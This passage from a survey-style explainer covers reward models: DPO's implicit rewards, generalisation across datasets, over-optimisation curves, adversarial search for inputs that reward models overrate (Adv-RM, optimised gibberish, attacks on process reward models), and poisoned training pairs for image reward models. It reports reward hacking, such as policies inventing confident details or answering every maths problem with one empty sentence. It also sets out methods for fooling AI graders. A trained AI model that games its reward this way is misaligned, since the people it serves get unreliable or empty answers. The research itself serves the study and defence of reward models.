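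### Explicit and implicit reward models

Some developers don't train a separate reward model. Direct preference optimisation, or DPO, uses human comparisons to adjust the language model itself, making preferred responses more likely and rejected ones less likely relative to a frozen copy of the original. The result contains an implicit reward model:

r(x, y) = β · ln( π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) )

π(y | x) is the probability that the trained language model produces response y to prompt x, π_ref(y | x) is the same probability for the frozen copy, and β is a constant. A response scores highly if training made it more likely. With β = 0.03, suppose training made response A 1,000 times as likely and response B half as likely. Their scores are 0.21 and −0.02, and the Bradley-Terry probability that a person prefers A is 0.56.

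*On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) compares this with explicit reward models, which output a score directly. The experiments trained both kinds from three language models with 2 or 7 billion parameters, using one of three preference datasets at a time, then tested them on five other datasets. Averaging the nine combinations of model and training data gives these accuracies:

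| Kind of reward model | Familiar dataset | Unfamiliar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit | 76.6% | 66.3% |
| Implicit (DPO) | 76.7% | 63.5% |

The explicit and implicit reward models performed about equally well on familiar data, but the explicit model did better in more than 90% of the comparisons on unfamiliar data. The implicit model appears to have trailed the explicit one by 3% on average and 7% at most, figures that the paper's summary describes as a drop. Both models lost much more when moved to new data, about 10 points for the explicit model and 13 for the implicit one.

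These datasets differ in both prompts and responses, so the study also tested its smallest language model with only the prompts or only the responses changed. The explicit model was more accurate in each case.

One explanation is that an implicit reward model has the harder task of assigning sensible probabilities to whole responses, while an explicit one only has to distinguish good responses from bad. Explicit models didn't always do better, though. When trained on conversations from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, the smallest implicit model scored 60.1% on RewardBench, while its explicit counterpart scored 56.3%.

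The difference also affected the policy, the language model trained with these reward models. The study used each kind of reward model to label new responses and continued training the smallest language model on those labels. After two rounds, the model's responses beat GPT-4's in 13.9% of comparisons when the explicit reward model supplied the labels and 11.1% when the implicit one did, up from 5.9% before any preference training.

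### From one preference dataset to another

In weak-to-strong training, a larger model, such as a reward model, learns from a smaller model's labels and may outperform the smaller model. Researchers use this setup to imitate people supervising AI systems whose work they can't fully check. Le, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, asked whether the larger model's gains carry over to a different dataset.

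The experiments used three datasets about helpfulness and three about harmlessness. A small model trained on half of one dataset with the correct labels, then labelled the other half to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. When the dataset was HelpSteer3, a collection of human judgments about helpfulness, the Llama model scored 75.7% on HelpSteer3's own test items, slightly above the small model's 74.0%. On Anthropic Helpful, another set of human judgments about helpfulness, the Llama model scored 54.4%, not far above chance.

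Weak labels were only part of the problem. Le and colleagues also trained the larger model on correct labels, with these results for Llama:

| Trained on | Tested on HelpSteer3 | Tested on Anthropic Helpful | Tested on UltraFeedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer3 | 79.3% | 61.0% | 73.5% |
| Anthropic Helpful | 67.8% | 72.6% | 71.5% |
| UltraFeedback | 71.3% | 64.7% | 77.3% |

In each column, the model trained on the matching dataset did best. Across both topics and both model families, models trained with correct labels on another dataset were on average 5.2 points less accurate than models trained on the test's own dataset. Training with weak labels instead of correct ones lowered accuracy by only another 1.2 points.

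The loss with correct labels differed widely by topic: calculated from the study's accuracies, it was 8.4 points for helpfulness and 2.0 for harmlessness. In some harmlessness tests, models trained on a different dataset did better than models trained on the one being tested. A Llama model trained on the RAIL dataset scored 96.5% on PKU-SafeRLHF, another dataset, while the model trained on PKU-SafeRLHF itself scored 89.3%. The study doesn't explain this result.

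Comparing a reward model's accuracy on its own test items with its accuracy on unfamiliar data can mislead. The Llama model trained on Anthropic Harmless scored 72.5% on its own test items and 92.6% on PKU-SafeRLHF, probably because the second test was easier. Comparing it with a model trained on the target dataset is more informative because this accounts for the test's difficulty.

Wrong verdicts in these tests can come from differences between datasets rather than a failure to understand the user. HelpSteer3's preferred responses average 389 tokens, compared with 56 for Anthropic Helpful, so a model could learn quite different preferences about length from each. The labels also come from different judges. Anthropic's annotators chose between two responses, HelpSteer3's graded how much better one was, and GPT-4 supplied the ratings in UltraFeedback. If two groups of judges disagree about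 what is helpful, a model that learned one group's standard should score worse on the other's labels. Le and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate this effect from an inability to handle new prompts or responses.

Their remedy, ANCHOR, assumes that training on one dataset pushes the model towards features that work only on that dataset. It adds a penalty when the model's internal representation of a response drifts too far from the one in a frozen copy made before preference training. In the HelpSteer3 example, this raised accuracy on Anthropic Helpful from 54.4% to 61.2%, about the same as with correct labels. Accuracy on HelpSteer3 also rose, to 77.6%. Training took about 14% longer in a representative run.

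The gains were uneven. Averaged over all the tests on unfamiliar datasets, the gap to a model trained on the target dataset shrank only from 6.4 to 5.5 points. In the same shift from HelpSteer3 to Anthropic Helpful, ANCHOR lowered a Qwen-family model's accuracy from 59.4% to 56.8%, below that of its small teacher. Keeping the original representation does not teach a model that the new judges use a different standard.

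### When the right answer depends on the user

The tests so far have one correct ranking of responses per prompt. But a lawyer and a teenager who ask what armed robbery is may need different answers, and if the request makes this clear, a reward model's ranking should reflect it. *RMGAP* (Zhou and Li, 2026) introduces a benchmark to test this.

Each of its 1,097 instances starts with an ordinary prompt. Language models wrote four responses to it that differ in formality, length, technicality, objectivity and structure. A language model then wrote four new prompts, each designed so that one of the responses would fit best. In an instance about armed robbery, for example, one prompt asks for a precise legal definition, which suits a terse, formal response, and another asks for an explanation for a safety workshop with teenagers, which suits a long, casual one. Two paraphrases of each prompt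 test whether the ranking depends on the phrasing.

Unlike *reWordBench*, the benchmark therefore also tests whether a model changes its ranking when the user wants something else.

The main measure, best-of-N accuracy, counts a success only if the model ranks the intended response above all three others. Random guessing would succeed 25% of the time. A model that ignores the prompt and always ranks the four responses in the same order would also score 25%, because its top-ranked response is the intended one for one prompt in four. That model would get 50% of two-way comparisons right and be perfectly consistent across paraphrases, so high consistency alone is weak evidence that a model judges responses well.

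Zhou and Li tested 24 reward models. The table includes the most accurate one and some others that are instructive. Consistency is the share of cases in which a model ranked the four responses in the same order for all three phrasings of a prompt.

| Model | Two-way accuracy | Best-of-N accuracy | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B, asked to rank all four | 69.8% | 49.3% | 16.3% |
| Skywork-Reward-V2 8B | 70.0% | 49.2% | 58.0% |
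| DeepSeek-V3.2, asked to rank all four | 67.8% | 46.8% | 10.1% |
| Qwen3-235B, scoring each response separately | 58.1% | 34.6% | 40.0% |

The most accurate model put the right response first only 49.27% of the time, though this is nearly twice the chance level. Qwen3-235B has roughly 30 times as many parameters as Skywork-Reward-V2 and did no better, so size is unlikely to be the main obstacle. Qwen3-235B was more accurate but much less consistent when it ranked all four responses at once than when it scored them one by one. Skywork-Reward-V2, an ordinary reward model, matched the accuracy of that ranking method and was far more consistent.

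Two-way accuracy overstates how often a reward model ranks the intended response above all the others. To rank it first among four, the model must get three comparisons right. A model that is right in 70% of comparisons would do this only 34% of the time if its mistakes were independent. Skywork-Reward-V2 reached 49% because mistakes cluster on the harder prompts. A developer who uses a reward model to pick one response from several should look at how often it ranks the intended response first.

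The benchmark also directly compares explicit and implicit reward models built on the same language model, Llama 3.1 8B. The explicit model scored 39.3% on best-of-N and the implicit one, trained with DPO, scored 31.1%. That gap is wider than the one between the two types on unfamiliar datasets in the 2024 study.

The correct answers in *RMGAP* come from the way language models wrote the prompts, not from people with those preferences. Other language models checked the items, and people inspected a random 20%. Some prompts may fit two responses almost equally well, particularly in mathematics and code, where there is less room for style, so the highest achievable score is probably below 100%. The best ordinary reward model scored 42% on mathematics and code and 56% on chat.

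In another respect, the test is too easy because its prompts spell out what the user wants, which real users often leave unsaid. The general-purpose reward model tested against people's choices in seven countries was given no description of what those people wanted. Even a model that interpreted every prompt perfectly would have to predict preferences the user never mentioned.

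## What happens when an optimiser searches for inputs that a reward model overrates?

Training a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring responses more likely, and each score has two parts:

score = true quality + error

Training optimises only the reward model's total score, including any error in it, so a training run also searches for the reward model's errors, even if nobody intends it to.

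An optimiser's search is hard for a reward model to withstand. Even a small experiment can score hundreds of thousands of responses, and the optimiser adapts to the specific reward model, whereas the edits in *reWordBench* are fixed.

### Choosing the best of 1,000

Suppose a policy writes 1,000 candidate responses. Quality and error are independent, and each follows a normal (bell-shaped) distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The scores then have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The highest of 1,000 normal draws lies on average 3.24 standard deviations above the mean, so the winning score is about 3.24 × 1.41 = 4.58. The winner's expected quality is

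score × variance of quality / (variance of quality + variance of error) = 4.58 × 1/2 = 2.29

Half of the apparent gain is real. A perfect judge would have picked a response with a quality of 3.24. If the errors had a standard deviation of 2, the winning score would rise to 7.25, but only a fifth of that, 1.45, would be real. Selection still raises quality in both cases, but by less than it raises the score.

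If we now add one candidate of average quality with an error of +10, its score of 10 beats 4.58 and it wins. The true gain then drops from 2.29 to zero. The average error over all 1,001 candidates changes by only about 0.01, and an ordinary accuracy test would probably miss the change.

The damage depends on how often the reward model greatly overrates a response. The table assumes that one response in 10,000 has average quality and an error of +10.

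| Candidates | Chance of at least one flawed candidate | Average winning score | Average quality of the winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100 | 1% | 3.6 | 1.8 |
| 1,000 | 10% | 5.1 | 2.1 |
| 10,000 | 63% | 8.3 | 1.0 |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 10.0 | 0.0 |

In over-optimisation, the reward model's score keeps rising while the quality of the responses peaks and then falls back to the average. Reinforcement learning can reach that point with fewer samples, because once the policy has produced one flawed response that the reward model overrates, training makes similar responses more common.

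### The first over-optimisation curves

Measuring such a curve accurately would take a huge number of human judgments. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a 6-billion-parameter reward model in place of people. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 comparisons, which they used to train and test smaller reward models, called proxies, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They optimised a policy against each proxy and scored the results with the gold model, so "true quality" in their study means the gold model's score.

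They measured the amount of optimisation by d, the square root of the KL divergence between the optimised policy and the original one. If a developer keeps the best of n responses, the divergence is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score:

best-of-n: gain = d(α − β·d)

reinforcement learning: gain = d(α − β·ln d)

The constant α sets how fast quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the proxy's errors reduce that improvement. With invented values of 1 for α and 0.2 for β, the gain under best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d is 2.5, which corresponds to about 1,400 candidates. The gain returns to zero at d = 5, which would take about 200 billion candidates. With these values, a developer who overshoots the peak somewhat loses little.

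Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data from up to 1,000 candidates, and it correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000. Larger proxies had a smaller β, so quality held up under more optimisation. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. A larger policy gained less from optimisation than a smaller one, but the gap between proxy and gold scores was about the same for both.

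Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in quality mainly to responses unlike the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers were always better in that data, the proxy may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps. Independent errors like those in the first part of the worked example can't explain the fall, because there a higher score always means higher expected quality.

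The gold model both supplied the training labels and judged the results, so the curves show only how the proxy departs from its labels. The researchers acknowledge that this method leaves out cases where human annotators choose a response that merely looks like what they want.

### Does quality always fall?

Later experiments have confirmed that reward model scores rise more than quality does, but quality doesn't always fall. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained small policies from the Qwen and Llama families against reward models of equal accuracy built from the same two families. They measured quality with two gold reward models with 8 billion parameters. Language models from an unrelated family checked the gold models' judgements and agreed with them on about 86% of sample pairs.

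After 600 training steps, between 41% and 66% of the gain in the proxy's score was not reflected in the gold models' scores. In one run, this share rose from 7% at step 50 to 39% at step 600. Yet the gold score mostly levelled off, and it never fell more than 0.10 standard deviations below its peak. Wang and colleagues attribute this to a penalty that kept the policy close to its starting point.

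More preference data also reduced the unconfirmed share of the gain. When proxies picked the best of 64 responses, that share was 42% for proxies trained on 5,000 comparisons, 25% for 20,000 and 17% for 80,000.

The policies learned different faults even though their reward models were equally accurate. The researchers asked each policy 300 questions about things that don't exist, such as invented laws and towns, and 300 ordinary factual questions. A language model labelled the answers, and a manual check of 50 labels found one borderline error.

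| Policy | Invented details about things that don't exist | Left factual questions unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 83% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Qwen reward model | 97% | 10% |
| Qwen, trained against the Llama reward model | 17% | 67% |
| Llama, before this training | 95% | 21% |
| Llama, trained against the Qwen reward model | 100% | 10% |
| Llama, trained against the Llama reward model | 30% | 98% |

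The Qwen reward model gave higher scores to confident detail, whether or not it was true. The Llama one gave higher scores to a show of diligence, so policies trained on it typically explained how to look up an answer instead of giving it. Someone who asks a plain factual question wants neither. Both reward models were 79.8% accurate on held-out comparisons, so accuracy did not indicate which fault a policy would learn.

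In other studies, quality did fall. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) trained policies on rubrics, or lists of criteria for a good response. In one run, the gold score on a separate benchmark of health questions peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell to about 28%, while the training score rose to 72%. Doing without a separate reward model does not help either. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality by GPT-4's choices between responses and found that Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning also fits methods such as DPO.

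### How far do more data and better accuracy help?

Gao and colleagues found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived one from a model much like the 1,000-candidate example. Qualities are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ, and the optimiser knows them only through M pairwise comparisons. They prove that

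expected gain ≤ σ·√( 2·min( K, ln(1 + 2pM) ) )

K is the maximum KL divergence allowed between the policy and the original policy, and p is the share of all responses that are relevant to a given prompt. The smaller of the two terms sets the limit. Once K exceeds the logarithm, only more comparisons can raise the limit, and moving further from the original policy has no effect on it.

Because of the logarithm, additional comparisons bring strongly diminishing returns. When M grows 500-fold, from 600 to 300,000, √(ln M) grows by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the rule over that range, with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the judge and up to 8,192 candidates per prompt. When the labels had no noise, a straight line in √(ln M) accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation in the peak gain. For the smallest proxies, ln M fitted almost as well, so the diminishing returns are better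 established than the exact formula. Aouad and colleagues also only selected or reweighted responses from a fixed policy. Training the policy could lead it to produce responses that the original would almost never write.

A reward model that is more accurate on a fixed test set isn't necessarily better to train with. In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of short stories. Some judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict, and others gave only the verdict. The reasoning judges were more accurate at every size tested, but policies trained with the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons.

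With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the policy's Elo rating peaked at 803 and then fell to 501 by step 460. With a verdict-only judge of the same size, it peaked at 961. Elo ratings are based on wins and losses, as in chess, and here a 32-billion-parameter model decided the wins. It had learned from Reddit votes on stories and matched 79% of the votes on pairs it hadn't seen.

That model may have been biased towards one side, since it was a verdict-only judge trained by the same method. A small follow-up with a different judge was inconclusive. The two kinds of judge also differed in how they were trained, so written reasoning may not explain the difference. The fall from 803 to 501 is harder to dismiss, because it compares one policy with an earlier version of itself.

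### Adv-RM: using disagreement to find bad responses

*Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (Bukharin, Qian and colleagues, 2025) introduces Adv-RM, a method for deliberately finding the reward model errors that ordinary training finds only by accident. Adv-RM trains a language model to write responses that the target reward model scores very high but a second reward model scores very low. The idea is that two reward models usually agree about familiar kinds of response, so a strong disagreement suggests an unfamiliar one that the target may be overrating.

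The attacking model earns this reward for each response:

R₁ − λ·R₂, if R₁ is above T

R₁ − C, otherwise

R₁ is the target's score and R₂ is the second model's score, both rescaled to the same average and spread. T is the average score that the target gives to ordinary responses to the prompt. C is large enough that a response below T always earns less than one above it.

The weight λ matters because the plain difference between the two models' scores can't separate good responses from bad ones. Suppose the target and the second model score response A at 5 and 2, and response B at 1 and −2. The difference is 3 for both, but A is probably a good response, since both models give it a positive score. With λ = 10, A earns 5 − 20 = −15 and B earns 1 + 20 = 21, so the attacker learns to write responses like B. When Bukharin and colleagues gave the two models equal weight, the attack's success rate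 fell from 93% to 16%. Without the threshold T, it fell to zero.

They first tested the attack in a synthetic setting like that of Gao and colleagues. A 70-billion-parameter reward model, the gold model, supplied the labels, and its scores were treated as true quality. The target and the second model each had 8 billion parameters and differed only in the random order of their training data. Under the standard criterion, an attack succeeds if it produces a pair of responses that the target and the gold model rank in opposite orders. Under the strict criterion, it must produce a response that the target scores above average and the gold model scores more than 1.96 standard deviations below average.

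| Attack, on 128 test prompts | Standard criterion | Strict criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Adv-RM | 100% | 100% |
| TextFooler (synonym replacement) | 18.8% | 0% |
| Training a policy for three times the best number of steps | 7.6% | 1.3% |
| Rewriting the response in another style | 0% | 0% |

The comparison with TextFooler favours Adv-RM, which can write anything, while TextFooler only swaps synonyms into a reasonable response. TextFooler's output will therefore rarely be among the worst by the gold model's standard, whatever weaknesses the target model has. The policy trained for too long, in the third row, is a more informative comparison. It usually still wrote good responses with minor quirks, such as excessive formatting, so Adv-RM found far worse errors in the reward model than ordinary training had.

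The researchers then attacked three reward models that ranked near the top of RewardBench. Four people judged 50 pairs for each method without knowing which attack produced them, and two large language models judged 128.

| Reward model | Success, human judges | Success, DeepSeek-R1 | Success, Llama 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron 70B | 83.0% | 71% | 24% |
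| Nemotron-4 340B | 78.9% | 76% | 82% |

The paper's introduction reports success rates of over 80%, which slightly overstates the attack's success against the largest model. But with so few pairs, the human-judged figures below 100% are uncertain by several percentage points. People judged TextFooler successful 13% to 20% of the time against the same three models.

The Llama judge flagged a failure in only 24% of the pairs, while people saw one in 83% for the same reward model. A developer who relied on that judge alone would have badly underestimated the problem. Language models may be fooled by some of the same responses as the reward model. Their figures are also lower because an attack counted only if the judge preferred the same response in both orders.

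Each reward model overrated responses with a different fault, which any reader would notice at once. The 27-billion-parameter model gave high scores to responses that merely repeated the prompt, the 70-billion-parameter model to long texts with gibberish in the middle, and the largest model to text without punctuation.

### Retraining on the attacks

Bukharin and colleagues also used the attacks to repair reward models. They paired each adversarial response with an ordinary, above-average response to the same prompt and labelled the ordinary one as better. After adding about 1,000 such pairs to the original comparisons, they trained a new reward model from scratch, attacked it and repeated the process. After two rounds, the attack no longer worked.

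No person checked these labels. They rest on the assumption that a response is bad if the two reward models disagree about it strongly enough. In the synthetic setting, this assumption held only for extreme cases. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 for adversarial responses but just −0.05 for ordinary ones, so disagreement is almost no help in judging the quality of an ordinary response.

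Policies trained against the repaired reward models kept improving for longer. The paper's introduction reports three times as many training steps before reward hacking (the paper's term for a policy raising its score without improving), while the results section reports two to three times as many. The judges were Llama 405B, DeepSeek-R1 and the 70-billion-parameter Nemotron reward model. In the synthetic setting, the best quality a policy reached rose only slightly, so the main benefit was that quality started to decline later. A developer who can measure quality well enough to stop training at the peak would therefore benefit less from the repair than one who can't.

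Accuracy on ordinary comparisons didn't fall, going from 83.3% to 84.0% on RewardBench. The whole procedure took 672 A100 GPU-hours, compared with 224 for ordinary training. Adding many more than 1,000 adversarial pairs made the policies worse, probably because the attacks resembled one another and the reward model learned their style.

That similarity is also a reason for caution about the repaired models. They passed a test that used the same attack that produced their training data. Jia and Liang's reading system passed the same kind of test, but then failed when the distracting sentence was moved. Adv-RM also can't find a response that both reward models overrate.

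### Gibberish that outscores good answers

Adv-RM's attacker wrote mostly recognisable language. Zhang, Huo and colleagues (2026) removed that restriction in *Fooling Reward Models with Gibberish*. They used reinforcement learning to search for meaningless text that a reward model would score highly, guided only by the scores. The main target, built on Llama 3.1 8B, ranked first on RewardBench 2, the successor to RewardBench. They ran two variants of the attack on it and repeated both on a reward model built on Qwen3 8B. The table gives average scores on 100 prompts, and the two columns use different scales.

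| Response | Llama-based reward model | Qwen-based reward model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.5 | 8.1 |
| Random tokens | −3.4 | −7.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, first variant | 33.6 | 16.9 |
| Optimised gibberish, second variant | 43.8 | 14.8 |

In the second variant, the Llama-based model scored all 800 responses higher than GPT-5's answers to the same prompts. When the prompt asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog, a jumble of programming terms and scraps of several languages scored 43.75, and GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Applying the Bradley-Terry formula to the average scores, 43.8 for the gibberish and 17.5 for GPT-5's answers, gives odds of more than 200 billion to one that a person would prefer the gibberish.

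No judge rated the quality of these responses. An attack counted as successful if its response outscored GPT-5's answer, on the assumption that any sensible answer is better than gibberish. The published examples make that assumption plausible.

The random tokens are about as far from the training data as text can be, yet the reward model correctly scored them well below real answers. The second variant's text also scored poorly before optimisation, averaging −18.2. Unfamiliarity alone was therefore not enough for a high score, and the search had to find the particular unfamiliar sequences that the reward model overrates.

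This reward model handles random tokens correctly on average, so a tester who tried only those would have concluded that it handles nonsense correctly. But an optimiser needs to find only a few sequences with a large positive error among the vast number possible, and it can use each score to judge whether it is getting closer. Image classifiers likewise handled random noise better than a directed attack of similar size.

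The experiment shows that the reward model's errors exist and that an optimiser can find them using only the model's scores. It doesn't show that ordinary training will reach those errors and end in gibberish. Zhang and colleagues designed the search to leave natural language and didn't penalise it for moving away from the original policy, whereas a normal policy starts with fluent text and many developers do apply such a penalty. However, Adv-RM's attacker started from an ordinary chat model and also learned to insert gibberish.

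### Reward models that score reasoning steps

Process reward models score each step of a solution instead of the whole response. Developers use them mainly for mathematics, where a person wants a correct answer and a tester can check it. *Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) tested three of these models. Two are Skywork models, with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters, that estimate after each step how likely the solution is to succeed. Their last estimate is the overall score. The third, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters, is designed to find the first error, and its lowest step score is the overall score.

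Rewording a correct solution usually changed the two larger models' scores by less than 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Their scores responded less reliably to faults. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered the Qwen model's score by 0.78 on average, but the Skywork model's by only 0.15. The paper's text reports that Skywork detects when a solution is paired with the wrong question and Qwen mostly doesn't, but this contradicts its summary table, which shows a larger average drop for Qwen.

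Tiwari and colleagues next used gradients to find 100 tokens that would raise the scores of flawed solutions to problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition for American school students. They optimised the tokens on eight solutions from 2024 and tested them on eight from 2025.

| Process reward model | 2025 solutions, unaltered | 2025 solutions, with the added tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Skywork 1.5B | 0.31 | 0.92 |
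| Skywork 7B | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| Qwen 7B | 0.29 | 0.25 |

On the eight solutions used for the search, the smallest model's score rose from 0.24 to 0.95. The two larger models seem more robust, though the sample is very small and a different search soon succeeded against one of them.

The researchers ran that search with ordinary reinforcement learning, training a small language model on the 2024 problems with a process reward model's score as the only reward. They then checked its final answers against the known ones. With the smallest Skywork reward model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. With the Qwen reward model, the score reached 1.0 within 100 steps and accuracy fell to zero. The language model had learned to answer every problem with a single sentence saying it would solve the problem step by step. That sentence gets full marks because the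 reward model checks for errors and the sentence contains none.

The gradient attack had failed on the same Qwen model because it could only add tokens to a flawed solution, and the flawed step still determined the lowest score. Reinforcement learning could drop the solution altogether. Resistance to one kind of search was therefore poor evidence of resistance to another, as with the image defences that stopped standard attacks but failed against adapted ones.

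To see what the Skywork model had rewarded, the researchers reworded the trained policy's solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 for the untrained policy. They attribute this drop, 43% of the gain from training, to style. The remaining 57% survived rewording, but the answers were still almost always wrong, so it didn't reflect any useful improvement in the mathematics.

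The choice of problems probably made these results worse. AIME is too hard for a policy with 1.5 billion parameters, so the policy rarely produced a correct solution for training to reinforce. In the 1,000-candidate example, this is like shrinking the variation in quality almost to zero while leaving the errors unchanged, so nearly all of the winning score comes from error. A policy that could already solve some of the problems might have gained some real accuracy before it found the empty sentence.

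## Do the failures carry over from classifiers to preference models, and between preference models?

Preference models could share the failures of classifiers in three ways. They could have the same kind of weakness, be vulnerable to the same attack method, or be fooled by the same adversarial input. Each of these claims needs its own evidence.

### The same weakness, the same method or the same input

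To show that two kinds of model share a weakness, researchers have to find the same pattern of errors in both. They have already found one in image classifiers and reward models, which both withstand random changes far better than a directed search.

Reward models take shortcuts, as language classifiers do. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) measured biases in five high-quality reward models, including the best available. The models still had problems with length, overconfidence and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), despite earlier work on these faults. They also favoured the styles of particular language models and were biased by the order of the answers.

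To show that an attack method carries over, researchers have to rerun its search on the preference model. The search can use that model's own gradients or scores, so success doesn't show that the preference model makes the same mistakes as the classifier. Howe and colleagues used the same procedure to attack spam classifiers, film-review classifiers and models that compare two responses. Other methods have carried over less well. TextFooler, for example, did much less damage to reward models than to BERT.

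The claim about a shared input is the hardest to test. Researchers have to make an input to fool one model, give it unchanged to another, and compare the result with how often the second model misjudges unaltered inputs. Suppose 30% of the responses that fool model A also fool model B. If B already misjudges 25% of the unaltered versions, the alterations explain only about 5 percentage points. Szegedy and colleagues included a comparison of this kind for images, using random noise. None of the reward model experiments described so far tested inputs made to fool an intent classifier.

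*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (Gleave, 2023) describes training an adversary to beat KataGo, a Go program that plays better than any human. The adversary won 97% of its games against KataGo, but only about 3% against two other strong programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, without further training. However, a Go player on the research team adapted the strategy after a few games and then often beat Leela Zero. The programs seem to share a weakness, even though the trained adversary's attack hardly transferred.

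### What a preference model inherits

Developers rarely train a preference model from nothing. They usually start with a pretrained language or vision model, which turns an input into a list of numbers called its representation, and add a layer that turns the list into a score:

score = w · h(x, y)

Here h(x, y) is the representation of prompt x and response y, and w is a list of weights learned from human comparisons. Some developers also train h on these comparisons, while others freeze it.

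If h is frozen, the scoring layer can't recover a distinction that the pretrained model has lost. The scores of two responses differ by at most the length of w times the distance between their representations. If w has length 5 and the representations are 0.02 apart, the scores differ by at most 0.1. The Bradley-Terry probability then can't exceed about 0.52, even if every annotator preferred the same response.

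The opposite fault is more useful to an attacker. If a change that people hardly notice shifts the representation a lot, it may also shift the score. Anyone who finds such a change using a public pretrained model has a starting point for attacking every reward model built on it.

It makes a failure more likely to carry over but doesn't guarantee that it will, because the scoring layers differ. Suppose a change moves the representation by (3, 0). The score rises by 3 in a reward model with weights (1, 0) but stays the same in one with weights (0, 1).

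*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) reports direct evidence of inheritance. It compared reward models built on two families of language models, Llama and Gemma, by having each reward model score every token in the vocabulary as a possible response. This showed which responses each one rated highest and lowest. The two groups differed systematically in the values they favoured.

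The paper traces these differences to the pretrained models. Subtracting one model's log probability for a response from the other's gives an implicit reward, much like the one in DPO. If Llama is three times as likely as Gemma to produce a word, the difference is ln 3, or about 1.1. Scores calculated this way showed the same biases as the reward models. This result concerns what reward models favour and does not show that they share adversarial inputs.

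Reward models with a shared origin can still make different errors. Adv-RM found responses on which two reward models disagreed sharply, even when the models differed only in the order of their training data. Because it searched for such disagreements, this result does not show how many errors the two models shared.

Another result from that study fits the idea of inheritance better. The Llama judge missed most of the failures in the reward model built on Llama 3.1, but far fewer in the other two. The same responses may have fooled both models because they come from the same family. But the attacks on each reward model also looked different, so the shared family may not be the reason.

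### Altered training pairs in image reward models

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *The Alignment Illusion*, tested how inheritance can affect reward models for image generators. These models learn from human choices between pairs of pictures and score how well a picture suits a prompt. They tested two designs, each with a new scoring network on top of a frozen vision-language model. One used CLIP and the other used BLIP, a similar public model.

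Altered pairs made up 2% of the training data. In each one, the better picture looked ordinary to people, but the frozen model represented it much like a picture with a feature the prompt hadn't requested. In a check on 120 pairs, annotators preferred the altered picture to a deliberately worse one 92% of the time, and they flagged fewer than 1% as odd. The labels therefore looked correct to people, but the reward models still learned preferences that nobody had expressed.

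The table shows how often each reward model preferred a picture with the unrequested feature, after training without and with the altered pairs.

| Subject of the prompt | Unrequested feature | CLIP-based model | BLIP-based model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit | Strawberries | 55.5% → 100% | 52.3% → 98.4% |
| A CEO | Baldness | 49.2% → 95.3% | 34.9% → 94.5% |
| A traffic accident | Blood | 25.8% → 97.6% | 7.8% → 89.8% |
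| A cat | Anime style | 45.3% → 91.4% | 38.2% → 88.3% |

The change for traffic accidents is the most striking, because both reward models had been averse to blood before.

Duan and colleagues then trained image generators on the false preferences. Stable Diffusion 3.5 drew strawberries for 6% of fruit prompts before reinforcement learning and 90% after it. The exception was anime cats, which the reward models had learned to favour but the same generator drew only 2% of the time after training.

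The generator probably didn't learn the preference because it had drawn no anime cats in 256 attempts before training, so training had almost nothing to reward. Duan and colleagues offer this explanation but don't test it. An older generator, Stable Diffusion XL, had drawn a few such cats before training, and it did learn the preference. A fault in a reward model may therefore do little harm until the policy produces something that the fault rewards.

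They also argue that reinforcement learning amplifies a small error in the reward model, because each update makes the favoured feature more common. Their results don't show that this feedback loop is necessary. DPO has no such loop, yet it produced the unrequested feature more often in eight of twelve comparisons.

This attack requires more access than sending inputs to a finished model, because the attacker has to know which frozen model the developer uses and get altered pictures into the training data. The experiment mainly shows that an old weakness of image models can reach a reward model through its representations, even when the human labels are sound.

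### From one judge to another

Developers also use general-purpose language models, called judges, to grade responses or pictures. Wang, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LLM Judges*, found that perturbations made for one multimodal judge can raise scores from others, including a reward model trained on preferences, though they barely moved GPT-5's scores. Yang, Hooi and colleagues (2026), in *Turning Bias into Bugs*, found that transfer between language-model judges is limited and asymmetric, so inputs made for one judge may fool a second more often than inputs made for the second fool the first.

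These are the closest tests of whether a finished input carries over from one model to another, and the result depends on the pair of models. A higher score doesn't always change a decision. On a 100-point scale, a 4-point rise puts a picture ahead of a rival only if the rival led by less than 4 points. Because transfer is asymmetric, a developer who plans to check one judge with another needs to know whether inputs made to fool the first also fool the second, which a good result in the other direction would not show.

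### Where the comparison with classifiers breaks down

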